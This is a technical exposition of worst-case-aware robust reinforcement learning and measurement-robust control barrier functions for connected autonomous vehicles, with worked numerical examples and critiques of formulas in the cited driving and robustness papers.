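Fixed transition probabilities are a doubtful assumption too, because human drivers don't all behave like those in the training data. In the CARLA highway tests, a human-driven vehicle brakes harder than any did during training, and the guarantees of an SA-MDP built from the training traffic don't cover that braking, even if every observation is correct. The convergence proof for robust Q-learning also requires infinitely many visits to every state, including the moments just before a collision. A simulator can only approximate this requirement, and a physical vehicle has to avoid those moments.

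## How the worst-case Q-function is estimated and used in training

The worst-case Bellman equation takes its minimum over every observation the adversary could show, which is far too many to try one by one when a CAV tracks several vehicles. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) searches over actions instead. A false observation harms a memoryless policy only by changing its action, so two false observations that lead to the same action do the same damage. The paper's method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), adds a critic for the worst-case Q-function to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. The robust method in the CARLA intersection tests uses the same kind of critic.

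### The worst-case Bellman operator

Liang and colleagues assume that the trained policy is deterministic, so $\pi(s)$ is a single action. The reachable-action set contains every action that some permitted observation would make the policy choose:

$$A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{ for some }\ \hat s\in B(s)\}.$$

If every permitted observation leads to the same action, the set has only one member. The worst-case Bellman operator $\mathcal T$ uses this set to turn any estimate $Q$ into a new one:

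$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This operator replaces Q-learning's maximum over all actions at the next state with a minimum over the reachable ones. Because the current action $a$ is given, $\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)$ accounts for errors only from the next state onward. Taking the minimum over the current reachable set also accounts for an error in the current observation and gives the worst-case value $\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)}\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)$.

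Liang and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to one fixed point, the worst-case Q-function $\tilde Q^\pi$. For a deterministic policy, the fixed-point equation is the SA-MDP equation from the previous section rewritten in terms of actions.

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also puts a minimum in the Bellman equation, but takes it over the environment's uncertainty, such as which next state occurs. Changing the policy doesn't alter that uncertainty, but it does alter the reachable-action set, and training uses this fact.

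### What the worst-case target rewards

Suppose a CAV keeps its speed, receives a reward of 1 and arrives at the edge of an intersection. There, the worst-case critic values yielding at 6 and going at −40, and the policy yields when its observation is correct. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of having kept speed depends on how the policy responds to errors:

- If a permitted error can make the policy go, the target is $1+0.9\times(-40)=-35$.
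- If the policy yields for every permitted observation, the target is $1+0.9\times6=6.4$.

The traffic is the same in both cases. The difference of 41.4 comes entirely from the policy's response to false observations.

The policy can learn to avoid the −35 by staying out of the dangerous state. Suppose the CAV could slow down earlier, for a reward of 0, and reach a state where even the worst reachable action is worth 5. Slowing down then has a worst-case value of 4.5. If an ordinary critic assigns the same values to the next actions, keeping speed is worth 6.4 and slowing down 4.5, so a non-robust policy learns to keep speed. Under the worst-case critic, slowing down has a much higher value than keeping speed. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent walking home past a bomb. Two routes earn similar rewards when observations are correct, but on the route close to the bomb, a very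 small change of action is enough to cause disaster.

The other way to avoid this is to make the policy yield for every permitted observation. The value of keeping speed then returns to 6.4, and the CAV does not need to slow down early. A policy that responds consistently despite observation errors can therefore also be less cautious.

The minimum does not depend on how likely an error is. If 1% of observations make the policy go, the average target is about 5.99, but the worst-case target is still −35. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) softens the operator by giving weight $\kappa$ to the worst observation and $1-\kappa$ to an average over permitted observations. With $\kappa=0.5$, the target in this example would be about −14.5. The softened operator is also a contraction, and the proof uses a step from Liang and colleagues.

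### Why no adversary has to be trained

The algorithm computes a target from a recorded transition, the policy network, the critic and the perturbation set. The transition can come from driving with correct observations, because the false observations at the next state are hypothetical. The algorithm identifies the actions that such observations could cause and uses the lowest value the critic assigns to any of them.

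Earlier methods trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, alternating between updates to the adversary and updates to the policy. The adversary needs its own experience in the environment and has to adapt whenever the policy changes. In the most direct version, its action is a complete false observation, so its task gets harder with every vehicle added to the input. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report that methods with a learned adversary need additional samples and an additional network, while WocaR needs only the additional network.

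When actions are continuous, Liang and colleagues find the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which took 18% of total training time in their experiments. A CAV with seven manoeuvres can find it by comparing at most seven values.

Andam and colleagues propose a method that also does without the second critic. It reweights recorded trajectories by how much more or less likely their actions would be under a misled policy. These weights multiply over time and can become extremely small or large. If each step's ratio is 0.9, for example, a trajectory of 100 steps gets a weight of about 0.00003. The method therefore uses short windows and truncates extreme weights. A critic that passes values back one step at a time has an advantage here.

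### How bounds on the network approximate the set

Finding the exact reachable-action set would mean checking the policy's output for every observation in $B(s)$. Interval bound propagation (IBP) approximates the set with much less computation. It starts with a range for each input, such as a position known to within two metres, and computes the range of every unit in the first layer. Those ranges become the inputs for the next layer, and so on to the output. No permitted observation can produce an output outside the final ranges.

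The ranges are often too wide because IBP treats the units in a layer as independent. Suppose the reported gap to an HDV is between 10 and 12 metres, and two units each output this gap unchanged. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −2 to 2. Tighter methods track some of these dependencies but require more computation.

For a policy with discrete actions, the network gives each action a score and the policy picks the highest. The approximate set includes action $i$ if its upper bound is at least the lower bound of every other action:

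$$\overline z_i\ \ge\ \underline z_j\qquad\text{for all } j\ne i.$$

Suppose the score for yielding lies between 1.2 and 2.0, and the score for going lies between 0.5 and 1.4. Since 1.4 is above 1.2, the set includes going, and the target is −35. But the observation that raises the score for going to 1.4 may also raise the score for yielding to 1.9. If yielding always scores higher than going, the correct target is 6.4, and the loose bounds have made the CAV's target 41.4 too low.

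For continuous actions, the policy usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution. Bounding the mean gives an interval for each control, and the critic searches the box that these intervals form.

### Exact value, lower bound or rough estimate

If the reachable set of actions and the Q-values are exact, the fixed point is the worst-case value of a deterministic policy. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a larger set. The extra actions cannot raise the minimum, so the fixed point becomes a lower bound on the worst-case value.

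A trained critic has neither guarantee. Its values come from a network fitted to samples, so they may be too high or too low. Gradient descent may miss the lowest value in a continuous set, which makes the target too high. The critic also has to learn that going is worth −40 using data from a policy that normally yields, so the estimate depends on how often random exploration has led the policy to try going.

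Liang and colleagues' algorithm for PPO uses IBP to bound the policy's actions, but according to their implementation notes, the experiments used projected gradient descent, which searches for an observation that pushes the action as far as possible. This search can stop before it finds the extreme, so the interval of actions may be too narrow and the result isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. On two simulated robots, the critic's estimates rise and fall with the rewards measured under the strongest attack tested. But reward normalization puts the estimates and rewards on different scales, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the estimates lie below the true values.

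The operator assumes that the vehicle takes its top-ranked action, but PPO policies sample actions during training and sometimes in use. Suppose yielding always ranks first, but under the most harmful permitted observation the policy has a 0.1 probability of going. The next state is then worth $0.9\times6+0.1\times(-40)=1.4$, and the correct target is 2.26. The set of top-ranked actions contains only yielding, so it gives a target of 6.4, which is too high. Andam and colleagues define the set to include any action that the policy might sample. A standard network for discrete actions gives every action some probability, so this set contains all of them and the target is −35, however unlikely going is.

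Pessimistic estimates can also ruin training. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) added the worst-case critic to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Although the implementation introduced both the error bound and the worst-case term gradually, performance fell drastically as the bound grew, until training collapsed. Tighter bounds than IBP didn't prevent this. As the perturbation set grew, the critic's estimates kept falling and the policy stopped producing useful actions for the next target. The method therefore doesn't automatically work with every reinforcement learning algorithm, even though its operator converges for a fixed policy.

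### The training objective

Liang and colleagues train the policy by minimizing a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{wst}}+\kappa_{\mathrm{reg}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

The loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ belongs to the ordinary algorithm and rewards high return with correct observations. The worst-case loss is the negative of the policy's average worst-case Q-value:

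$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,\tilde Q^\pi(s_t,a).$$

The third loss penalizes the policy for changing its output when the observation changes.

In the example, keeping speed has an ordinary value of 6.4 and a worst-case value of −35, while slowing down has a value of 4.5 for both. Slowing down scores higher once $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ exceeds 0.048, so even a small weight can change the chosen action when the collision penalty is large. Liang and colleagues raised the weight gradually from 0 to 0.8 for three simulated robots and to 0.5 for a fourth, but those values are of little use for a vehicle with a different reward scale.

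*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) suggests setting the weight automatically. It treats robustness as a constraint, such as a minimum worst-case return. The weight grows while the policy violates the constraint and shrinks once the policy satisfies it. A designer may find it easier to choose a minimum return than a weight, although the algorithm still has to estimate whether the policy meets that minimum.

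The critic's values are fixed during a policy update, so the worst-case loss makes "yield" more likely under the correct observation but doesn't directly change the policy's response to the false observation, which is to go. The penalty makes the two responses more similar, which can remove "go" from the reachable set. But the penalty alone doesn't teach the CAV to avoid situations where a small mistake would be disastrous.

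Andam and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the two losses work well together. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's average return with correct observations and $J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$ its return under the best adversary. They prove

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\tilde A]+2\alpha\,\mathbb E[D_{TV}],\qquad \alpha=\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\tilde A=\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde V^\pi(s)$ is the worst-case advantage, and both averages are over the policy's behavior with correct observations. As before, $\alpha$ is the corrected constant from the previous section.

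The theorem's bound is valid, but it doesn't show that the worst-case loss makes a policy more robust. By a standard identity, the gap on the left equals $\mathbb E[\tilde A]/(1-\gamma)$. Moving that term to the left and dividing by two leaves a gap of at most $\alpha\,\mathbb E[D_{TV}]$, which is the bound for the penalty alone. A better reason to combine the two losses is that they serve different purposes.

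WocaR also has a deep Q-learning version, which has no separate policy network. It trains an ordinary Q-network, a worst-case critic and a "robust" Q-network, and the agent takes the action that the robust network ranks highest. The robust network learns from a weighted average of the values from the other two. The weights appear to be swapped in the printed algorithm. The worst-case weight starts at 0, but the formula multiplies the ordinary values by it, so early training would use only worst-case values.

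*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) uses a single Q-function for both purposes. Its operator uses the true-state value of the action that would be best if the false observation were correct. The paper proves that the ordinary optimal Q-function is a fixed point of this operator under a consistency assumption, which in effect means that permitted errors don't change the best action. This assumption fails at the intersection in the example, where permitted errors do change the best action.

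### More weight on critical states

A policy that responds identically to every permitted observation would be safe from errors but might also miss real differences in traffic. Liang and colleagues therefore make the penalty larger where a wrong action costs more:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N w(s_t)\max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. They define the state-importance weight as

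$$w(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Each state's weight is the difference between the values of its best and worst actions. At an intersection where yielding is worth 6 and going is worth −40, the weight is 46. On an empty road where the best action is worth 6 and the worst is worth 5, the weight is 1, so the same change in the policy is penalized 46 times as heavily at the intersection. In the video game Pong, the highest weights were in states where the ball was close to the agent's paddle.

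PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so its version uses $w(s)=V^\pi(s)-\min_a\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)$ instead. This weight differs slightly in that it can be large even when the current action doesn't affect the worst case. For example, if a state has an ordinary value of 6.4 and every action has a worst-case value of −35, the weight is 41.4. The penalty may then make the policy less responsive in a state where the danger comes later. The weight is never negative when both values are exact, but it can be when they are estimated by two separately trained networks. A negative weight would reward the policy for reacting to observation errors, so an implementation should set negative weights to zero.

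### Robust MAPPO

The driving method has two versions, which train the policy in much the same way. The first, used in the CARLA intersection tests, combines a robust form of MAPPO with the safety shield. The later version, from *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), replaces the shield with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes a short sequence of future controls and applies the first one.

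Each CAV has a worst-case Q-network in addition to MAPPO's policy and value networks. The later version writes the worst-case critic as $\tilde Q_i(s_i,a_i)$, so its inputs are the CAV's own information, which includes what it receives about other vehicles, and its own action. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Each CAV chooses a manoeuvre, with some random exploration.
2. The safety controller converts the manoeuvre into steering and acceleration, and returns a penalty if it cannot find a safe control.
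3. The vehicles move, and the algorithm stores each CAV's state, manoeuvre, reward and next state in a shared memory.
4. After the episode, the algorithm updates the value network and the worst-case critic.
5. It then updates the policy, using both critics, and adjusts the weight on the worst-case values, which starts at zero.

The policy update replaces the advantage in MAPPO's clipped objective with

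$$X_t=\hat A_t+\kappa\,\tilde Q_t ,$$

so a manoeuvre becomes more likely if it turned out better than expected, or if it remains good when later observations are wrong. Written with consistent signs, each CAV should maximize

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\min\big(\rho_tX_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)X_t\big)-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

The penalty needs a minus sign here because the CAV should avoid changes in its policy. Zhang and colleagues call their formula a loss, which would require a minus sign on the clipped term, but they print both the clipped term and the penalty with plus signs. Minimizing the printed formula would make good manoeuvres less likely, while maximizing it would make the policy more sensitive to errors. The PPO pseudocode of Liang and colleagues has the same mistake, although their main text and the later formulas of Andam and colleagues have the correct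 signs.

The printed formula also clips differently from PPO. It takes the smaller of $\rho$ and its clipped value, then multiplies by $X_t$, whereas PPO multiplies both by $X_t$ before taking the smaller. The results are the same when $X_t$ is positive, but when it is negative, the printed formula lets the update reduce an action's probability without limit and stops correcting a bad action whose probability has already risen by more than $\epsilon$. The printed order may only be shorthand, but an implementation should use PPO's order.

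Negative values of $X_t$ are likely to be common, since the highway tests had returns of around −350. Suppose two reachable manoeuvres have advantages of zero and worst-case values of −20 and −60. With $\kappa=0.5$, their scores are −10 and −30, so the update makes either manoeuvre less likely whenever it appears in the data. Over many samples, the better manoeuvre still becomes more likely because the worse one is penalised more, but a small batch that contains only the better one makes it less likely.

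Subtracting the state's worst-case value, −60, would change the scores to 20 and 0. Andam and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged when the objective has no clipping. With clipping, the sign of the score determines which changes PPO limits, so training with and without the subtraction can lead to different policies.

The safety controller affects what the worst-case critic learns. During training, the policy and the controller receive correct observations. If the policy chooses to go, the controller may still brake because it has the HDV's true position, and the recorded outcome is then harmless. In the tests, the controller receives the same false position as the policy. The critic's minimum accounts for errors in the policy's observations but not in the controller's, so it may underestimate the danger unless the controller can tolerate those errors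 on its own.

### Whether the method needs to know the errors

The algorithm needs a perturbation set to compute which actions are reachable and how much the policy changes under false observations. It doesn't need a probability distribution for the errors or recorded examples of them, and Zhang and colleagues don't add errors to the training data. They write that the algorithm needs one more critic but "no prior knowledge of uncertainties", which is accurate only if the perturbation set doesn't count as prior knowledge.

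If the observation set contains only the true state, the reachable set contains only the policy's normal action. The worst-case critic then estimates the ordinary Q-function and the penalty is zero, so training is almost the same as it would be without the robust method. If the observation set contains every possible observation, the minimum is taken over every action the policy ever takes. The designer has to choose a set between these extremes, based on the errors they expect the vehicle to meet.

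Suppose the policy at the intersection switches from yielding to going when the HDV's reported position is more than three metres behind its true position. The worst-case target is then 6.4 with an error bound of two metres and −35 with a bound of four metres. Neither version of the driving paper states the bound used in training. The errors in the tests range from at most two metres to about 11, so a critic trained for the smaller errors would rate some states as safe even though the larger errors cause a crash in them.

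Liang and colleagues allow the same maximum error in every input. In the driving problem, only the data about other vehicles may be wrong, and positions and speeds have different units. A suitable set of possible observations would therefore fix the CAV's own entries and set separate error limits for the other vehicles' positions and speeds. IBP can easily handle such a set because it starts with a separate range for each input.

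Smith and colleagues take the opposite approach for delayed messages, basing the delays in simulated training on the latency they measured between their vehicles. This ties the training to a particular radio system, but it gives the designer evidence for the chosen delays. A designer could use similar measurements to set the error bound for a worst-case critic.

### When teammates are misled too

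The worst-case critic for one CAV takes its minimum over that CAV's own actions:

$$r_i+\gamma\min_{a_i'\in A_i(s')}\tilde Q_i(s_i',a_i'),$$

where $A_i(s')$ is its reachable-action set at the next state. The other CAVs' behaviour enters only through the recorded rewards and next states. During training, those CAVs act on correct observations. The critic therefore estimates what happens if this CAV is misled and its teammates behave normally.

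Suppose two CAVs both plan to yield at a narrow gap. If one goes by mistake, it gets through, but if both go, they collide:

| | CAV 2 yields | CAV 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| CAV 1 yields | 6 | 5 |
| CAV 1 goes | 5 | −40 |

If a permitted error can make either CAV go, each critic's lowest value is 5, because the other CAV yields in the data. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, both targets are 5.5. But an adversary that misleads both CAVs at once lowers the true worst-case target to −35. The separate minima are therefore not a lower bound on the group's return, even if every network is exact.

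Joint errors like this are plausible because the CAVs share data. If one broadcasts a false position for an HDV, several others may act on it together. Zhang and colleagues produce this effect in their tests by applying offsets to chosen vehicles.

The penalty on policy change offers some protection because the algorithm applies it to every CAV. If the penalty makes both policies yield for all permitted observations, the collision is no longer reachable. The problem remains wherever several vehicles each still have more than one reachable action.

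A joint critic would address it directly by taking the minimum over combinations of reachable actions. The state-adversarial game of Han and colleagues needs this kind of minimum because its adversaries are coordinated. With three CAVs, there are only eight combinations to check if each has two reachable manoeuvres, and 343 if each can reach all seven. The CAVs would need this critic only during training, so they could still act separately on the road.

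Getting enough data would be harder than computing the minimum. If each of the two CAVs independently tries going 5% of the time at the gap, both go in only one of every 400 visits.

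## Controllers that keep a safe distance despite measurement error

A policy with a high expected return may carry a small risk of a crash. In the intersection example, always accelerating has a higher expected return than always braking if HDVs run the light in fewer than about 7% of crossings.

Objectives that give more weight to bad outcomes reduce this problem but don't remove it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on the average of its worst 25% of outcomes. By that measure, braking scores higher than accelerating only when HDVs run the light in more than about 1.7% of crossings. The worst-case critic is stricter, but it is a learned estimate and only one term in the training objective.

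The driving papers therefore pair the learned planner with a controller that enforces a safety condition at every time step. The planner chooses a manoeuvre, and the controller limits the vehicle's acceleration and steering.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) $h(x)$ assigns a number to the physical state $x$, here the positions and speeds of the vehicles. The states with $h(x)\ge0$ form the safe set. This set is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves.

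To make the set forward invariant, the controller must always choose a control $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\lambda h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout the drive, $h$ stays above $h(0)e^{-\lambda t}$ and so never becomes negative. For $h$ to count as a CBF, a suitable control must exist at every point of the safe set.

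Many controls may satisfy the condition, and the usual choice is the one closest to the control the planner proposed. Finding it means minimizing the squared difference between the two controls, which is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

This guarantee assumes that the controller has the true state. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) show how the guarantee can fail, using a simulated Segway that must stop before a line. When the measured position was 0.4 metres short of the true one, the ordinary filter let the Segway cross the line after three seconds, while a filter that allowed for the error kept it safe.

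Let $X(\hat x)$ be the set of all true states that could have produced the measurement $\hat x$. The robust condition requires the chosen control to be safe in every one of them:

$$\min_{x\in X(\hat x)}\big[\dot h(x,u)+\lambda h(x)\big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This set is the reverse of the perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains the observations that one true state may produce.

### A car-following example

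Suppose a CAV follows another vehicle, and its designer wants a gap of at least 5 metres plus the distance the CAV covers in one second. With $d$ for the gap in metres and $v$ for the CAV's speed in metres per second, the barrier is

$$h=d-v\times1\,\mathrm{s}-5 .$$

Smith and colleagues use a barrier of this form on small-scale vehicles. If the leader's speed is $v_L$ and the CAV's acceleration is $a$, the gap changes at the rate $v_L-v$, so $\dot h=v_L-v-a$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the condition becomes

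$$a\ \le\ v_L-v+0.5h .$$

The CAV travels at a known speed of 10 metres per second and measures a gap of 25 metres and a leader speed of 8 metres per second. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 3 units, the most dangerous possibility is a gap of 22 metres and a leader speed of 5 metres per second.

| | Measurement taken as exact | Errors of up to 3 m and 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 25 m | 22 m |
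| Leader's speed | 8 m/s | 5 m/s |
| $h$ | 10 | 7 |
| Limit on $a$ | 3 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |

The ordinary controller lets the CAV accelerate at up to 3 m/s², while the robust one, given the same measurement, makes it brake at 1.5 m/s² or more.

The difference grows if the error persists. Suppose the measured gap is always 3 metres too long, the leader's measured speed is always 3 metres per second too high, and the planner always requests the highest speed the controller permits. Behind a leader moving at 5 metres per second, the CAV ends up only 1 metre away under the ordinary condition but keeps the intended 10 metres under the robust one.

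When the measurements are correct, the robust controller keeps the CAV farther back than necessary. Behind a leader at 8 metres per second, the ordinary controller lets the CAV get as close as 13 metres, while the robust one keeps it at least 22 metres away. The extra distance equals the position error plus the speed error divided by $\lambda$, which here is $3+3/0.5=9$ metres. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduces the extra distance to 6 metres, but the CAV then brakes later and harder when it approaches a slower vehicle.

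### The safety shield

The shield designed by Zhang and colleagues uses the method of Cosner and colleagues, which evaluates the ordinary condition at the measurement and subtracts a margin rather than searching for the worst state. The margin is the error bound multiplied by the fastest rate at which the terms of the condition can change with the error.

This is simple to compute but can be more cautious than necessary. In the car-following example, the position and speed errors combine into a single bound of $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx4.24$. The condition changes at a rate of 1 with the leader's speed and 0.5 with the gap, so the margin is $1.5\times4.24\approx6.4$. Using the worst state lowers the limit by only 4.5. The CAV therefore has to brake at about 3.4 m/s² with the margin, compared with 1.5 m/s² with the worst state.

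Cosner and colleagues also include a margin that grows with the size of the control, in case measurement error makes the control's effect uncertain. Zhang and colleagues leave this margin out, which is justified in their setting because the effect of the CAV's acceleration on its barrier depends on the CAV's own speed, which they assume it knows exactly.

Their required following distance has three parts: a reaction distance proportional to the CAV's speed, the difference between the two vehicles' hard-braking distances, and a fixed distance. A similar barrier protects the space between the CAV and a vehicle behind it. At an intersection, the shield projects each crossing vehicle's position and velocity onto the CAV's path and treats the vehicle as a "pseudo" car ahead, which reduces a two-dimensional problem to car-following.

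The shield allows a manoeuvre if the quadratic program has a solution. In the example with errors, it should rule out accelerating and keeping the same speed, which leaves braking and perhaps a lane change.

The quadratic program as printed would not do this. The planner's control appears only in the quantity to be minimized, so it doesn't affect whether a solution exists. The program also doesn't limit acceleration, so if the only constraint comes from a vehicle ahead, braking hard enough always satisfies it, and "accelerate" passes the test along with "brake". For the test to work, an implementation must restrict the control to the range for each manoeuvre. Smith and colleagues add limits on speed and acceleration to their program, but these are the same for every manoeuvre.

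### Model predictive control with robust barriers

In the later version of the method, by Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, the planner chooses a manoeuvre and model predictive control (MPC) then carries it out. Each control sequence that MPC plans must follow the manoeuvre and satisfy the barrier conditions.

In the example, if the planner makes the unsafe choice to accelerate, the shield rejects the manoeuvre, while MPC can accept it and brake at 1.5 m/s² until the gap is large enough. A shield can only allow or forbid a lane change, whereas MPC can also adjust its timing and path. The later version uses an ellipse to define the unsafe region, so its barrier covers both sideways and forward distance.

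The later paper states its robust condition as a minimum over all bounded errors, as in the formula above, instead of using a fixed margin. For the car-following barrier, this would give the limit of −1.5 m/s². However, the printed optimization problem refers to the ordinary condition instead of the robust one, which is probably a slip. An implementation that followed it literally would not be protected against measurement error.

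### How the planner learns from infeasible controls

Sometimes no permitted control satisfies every barrier condition, for example when a slow vehicle is close ahead and another is close behind. Both designs then penalize the learner. The shield version applies the penalty for the emergency stop, while the later version applies it whenever the MPC problem has no solution.

Suppose a lane change gains 3 units of return but leaves the controller without a feasible control in one attempt out of five. A penalty of 20 for each such failure turns the gain into an average loss of 1, so the planner learns to stay in its lane. The planner usually receives these penalties before any contact, so it gets many more warnings than it would from collisions alone.

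If the controller uses the robust condition during training, the penalty also accounts for measurement errors that have not occurred. A position that leaves enough room when the measurement is exact may become infeasible once the controller allows for a 3-metre error. The planner can learn to avoid such positions even though all its training observations are correct. However, the penalty only changes average returns, so it makes infeasible situations rarer but does not rule them out.

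### What the guarantee needs

The error bound must be correct. In the harsher CARLA tests, errors reach about 11 metres and 5.5 metres per second. If the leader always appears farther away and faster by these amounts, a controller designed for errors of 3 metres and 3 metres per second aims for a gap of $v_L-8$ metres. When the leader moves at 5 metres per second, that gap is negative, so the CAV hits the leader. Zhang and colleagues do not report which bound their shield used.

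A bound of 11 metres and 5.5 metres per second would protect the CAV from those errors, but the CAV would have to stay 35 metres behind a leader travelling at 8 metres per second. Given the measurement in the example, it would have to brake at 8 m/s², roughly the most a car can manage on a dry road.

In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) construct robust control barrier functions (CBFs) without knowing the size of the error in advance. This makes the controller easier to design, but if the error has no limit, a measured gap could still correspond to any true gap. Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that such CBFs depend on two parameters that do not adapt to the error, so violations remain possible. A version that adjusts these parameters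 has a weaker guarantee when errors are large, covering only an enlarged safe set.

The controller also needs a correct model of how its vehicle responds. On a wet road, the CAV may brake less than the model predicts, so that $h$ falls faster than the condition allows. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) estimate unknown model parameters while the system runs and tighten the safety condition according to proven bounds on the estimation error.

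The shield also relies on an assumption about how other drivers behave. Its barrier includes the leader's braking distance, so $\dot h$ depends on the leader's acceleration. A CAV has only an HDV's position and speed, so its controller must assume an acceleration. If it assumes constant speed when the HDV is braking hard, it may treat the safety condition as satisfied when it is not.

There must also be a feasible control that satisfies the condition. Suppose the CAV is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind a stationary vehicle. The simple barrier is then zero, and the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². A CAV that can only brake at 8 m/s² cannot satisfy the condition, even though it could stop in about 6 metres. The shield's barrier accounts for braking distance, which makes such cases less likely.

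Cosner and colleagues address this with a backup controller, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. Their filter keeps the vehicle in states from which the backup controller can reach a known safe region without leaving the safe set. A safe control then always exists if measurements are exact. With measurement error, the designer must also verify that the tighter conditions still have a solution. Daş and colleagues prove that their backup method is safe when control inputs are limited.

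Finally, the controller must receive data on every relevant vehicle. It applies one barrier constraint per reported vehicle, so a car hidden behind a lorry adds no constraint, however large the error bound. A ghost vehicle adds an unneeded constraint, which can make the CAV brake or stop.

### Less cautious barriers

Protecting against every possible state can leave a vehicle unable to choose a direction. If an obstacle straight ahead may be slightly to the left or right, steering left is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. The robust condition may then rule out both directions, even though the vehicle could pass on either side if it committed to one. Rober and colleagues find this problem in methods that require one control to be safe for the whole set of states. With methods that add a margin to the condition at the measured state, vehicles tend to collide instead as the error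 grows. Some of these methods lose their guarantee, and for others, including the kind that Zhang and colleagues use, a valid barrier may no longer exist.

The compromise takes the worst case only over the part of $\dot h+\lambda h$ that does not depend on the control, and uses the measured state to predict the control's effect. In car-following, acceleration has the same effect in every possible state, so the limit remains −1.5 m/s². Around an obstacle, the vehicle can choose a side. After computing the control, the method checks whether the remaining safety margin covers the largest possible error in the control's predicted effect. If it does, the robust condition holds.

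Rober and colleagues also train a neural network to supply the margin. The network first learns to copy the worst-case calculation, and further training in simulated runs shrinks the margin where the true state allows a smaller one. The learned margin is less cautious and faster to compute but has no formal guarantee. Each simulated run uses one constant offset, so this stage of training doesn't cover errors that change during a run.

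Another way to reduce caution is to adjust the barrier to the planner's reliability. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, change only the rate $\lambda$. They raise it when the policy's observations resemble its training data and lower it when they look unfamiliar. Every permitted rate keeps the original guarantee as long as the filter's assumptions hold. They tested the method in a simulator for small racing cars, with 60 laps per setting:

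| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, $\lambda=0.08$ | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive, $\lambda=0.55$ | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adaptive | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The filter's model assumed normal grip, so its safety guarantee did not cover the slippery track. The adaptive filter still avoided crashes there, although it could not measure friction. It became cautious at sharp corners because the policy had not been trained on such corners, which were also where low grip was most dangerous. On a familiar road that had turned icy, the policy's confidence could stay high, and the filter would remain permissive.

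Li and colleagues go further and change the safety condition itself:

$$\Delta h+\hat w+\delta(\sigma)+\lambda h\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the predicted change in $h$ over one time step, and $\hat w$ is a neural network's correction for errors in that prediction. The uncertainty $\sigma$ combines five critics' disagreement about the worst outcomes with the spread of those outcomes. When $\sigma$ is below its 95th percentile, the term $\delta(\sigma)$ is positive and relaxes the condition. Above that percentile, it is negative and tightens the condition, twice as steeply once $\sigma$ passes its 97.5th percentile.

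In familiar traffic, the barrier is therefore looser than the standard one for most decisions. A positive $\delta$ allows $h$ to fall even when $h=0$, so the original safe set is no longer forward invariant. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value in one of the two versions tested, each unit of $\delta$ reduces the lower bound on $h$ by ten units. The barrier includes a safety buffer, so a slightly negative $h$ isn't yet a collision. The learned correction doesn't restore the formal guarantee, because a network that predicts errors accurately on average doesn't bound the largest error.

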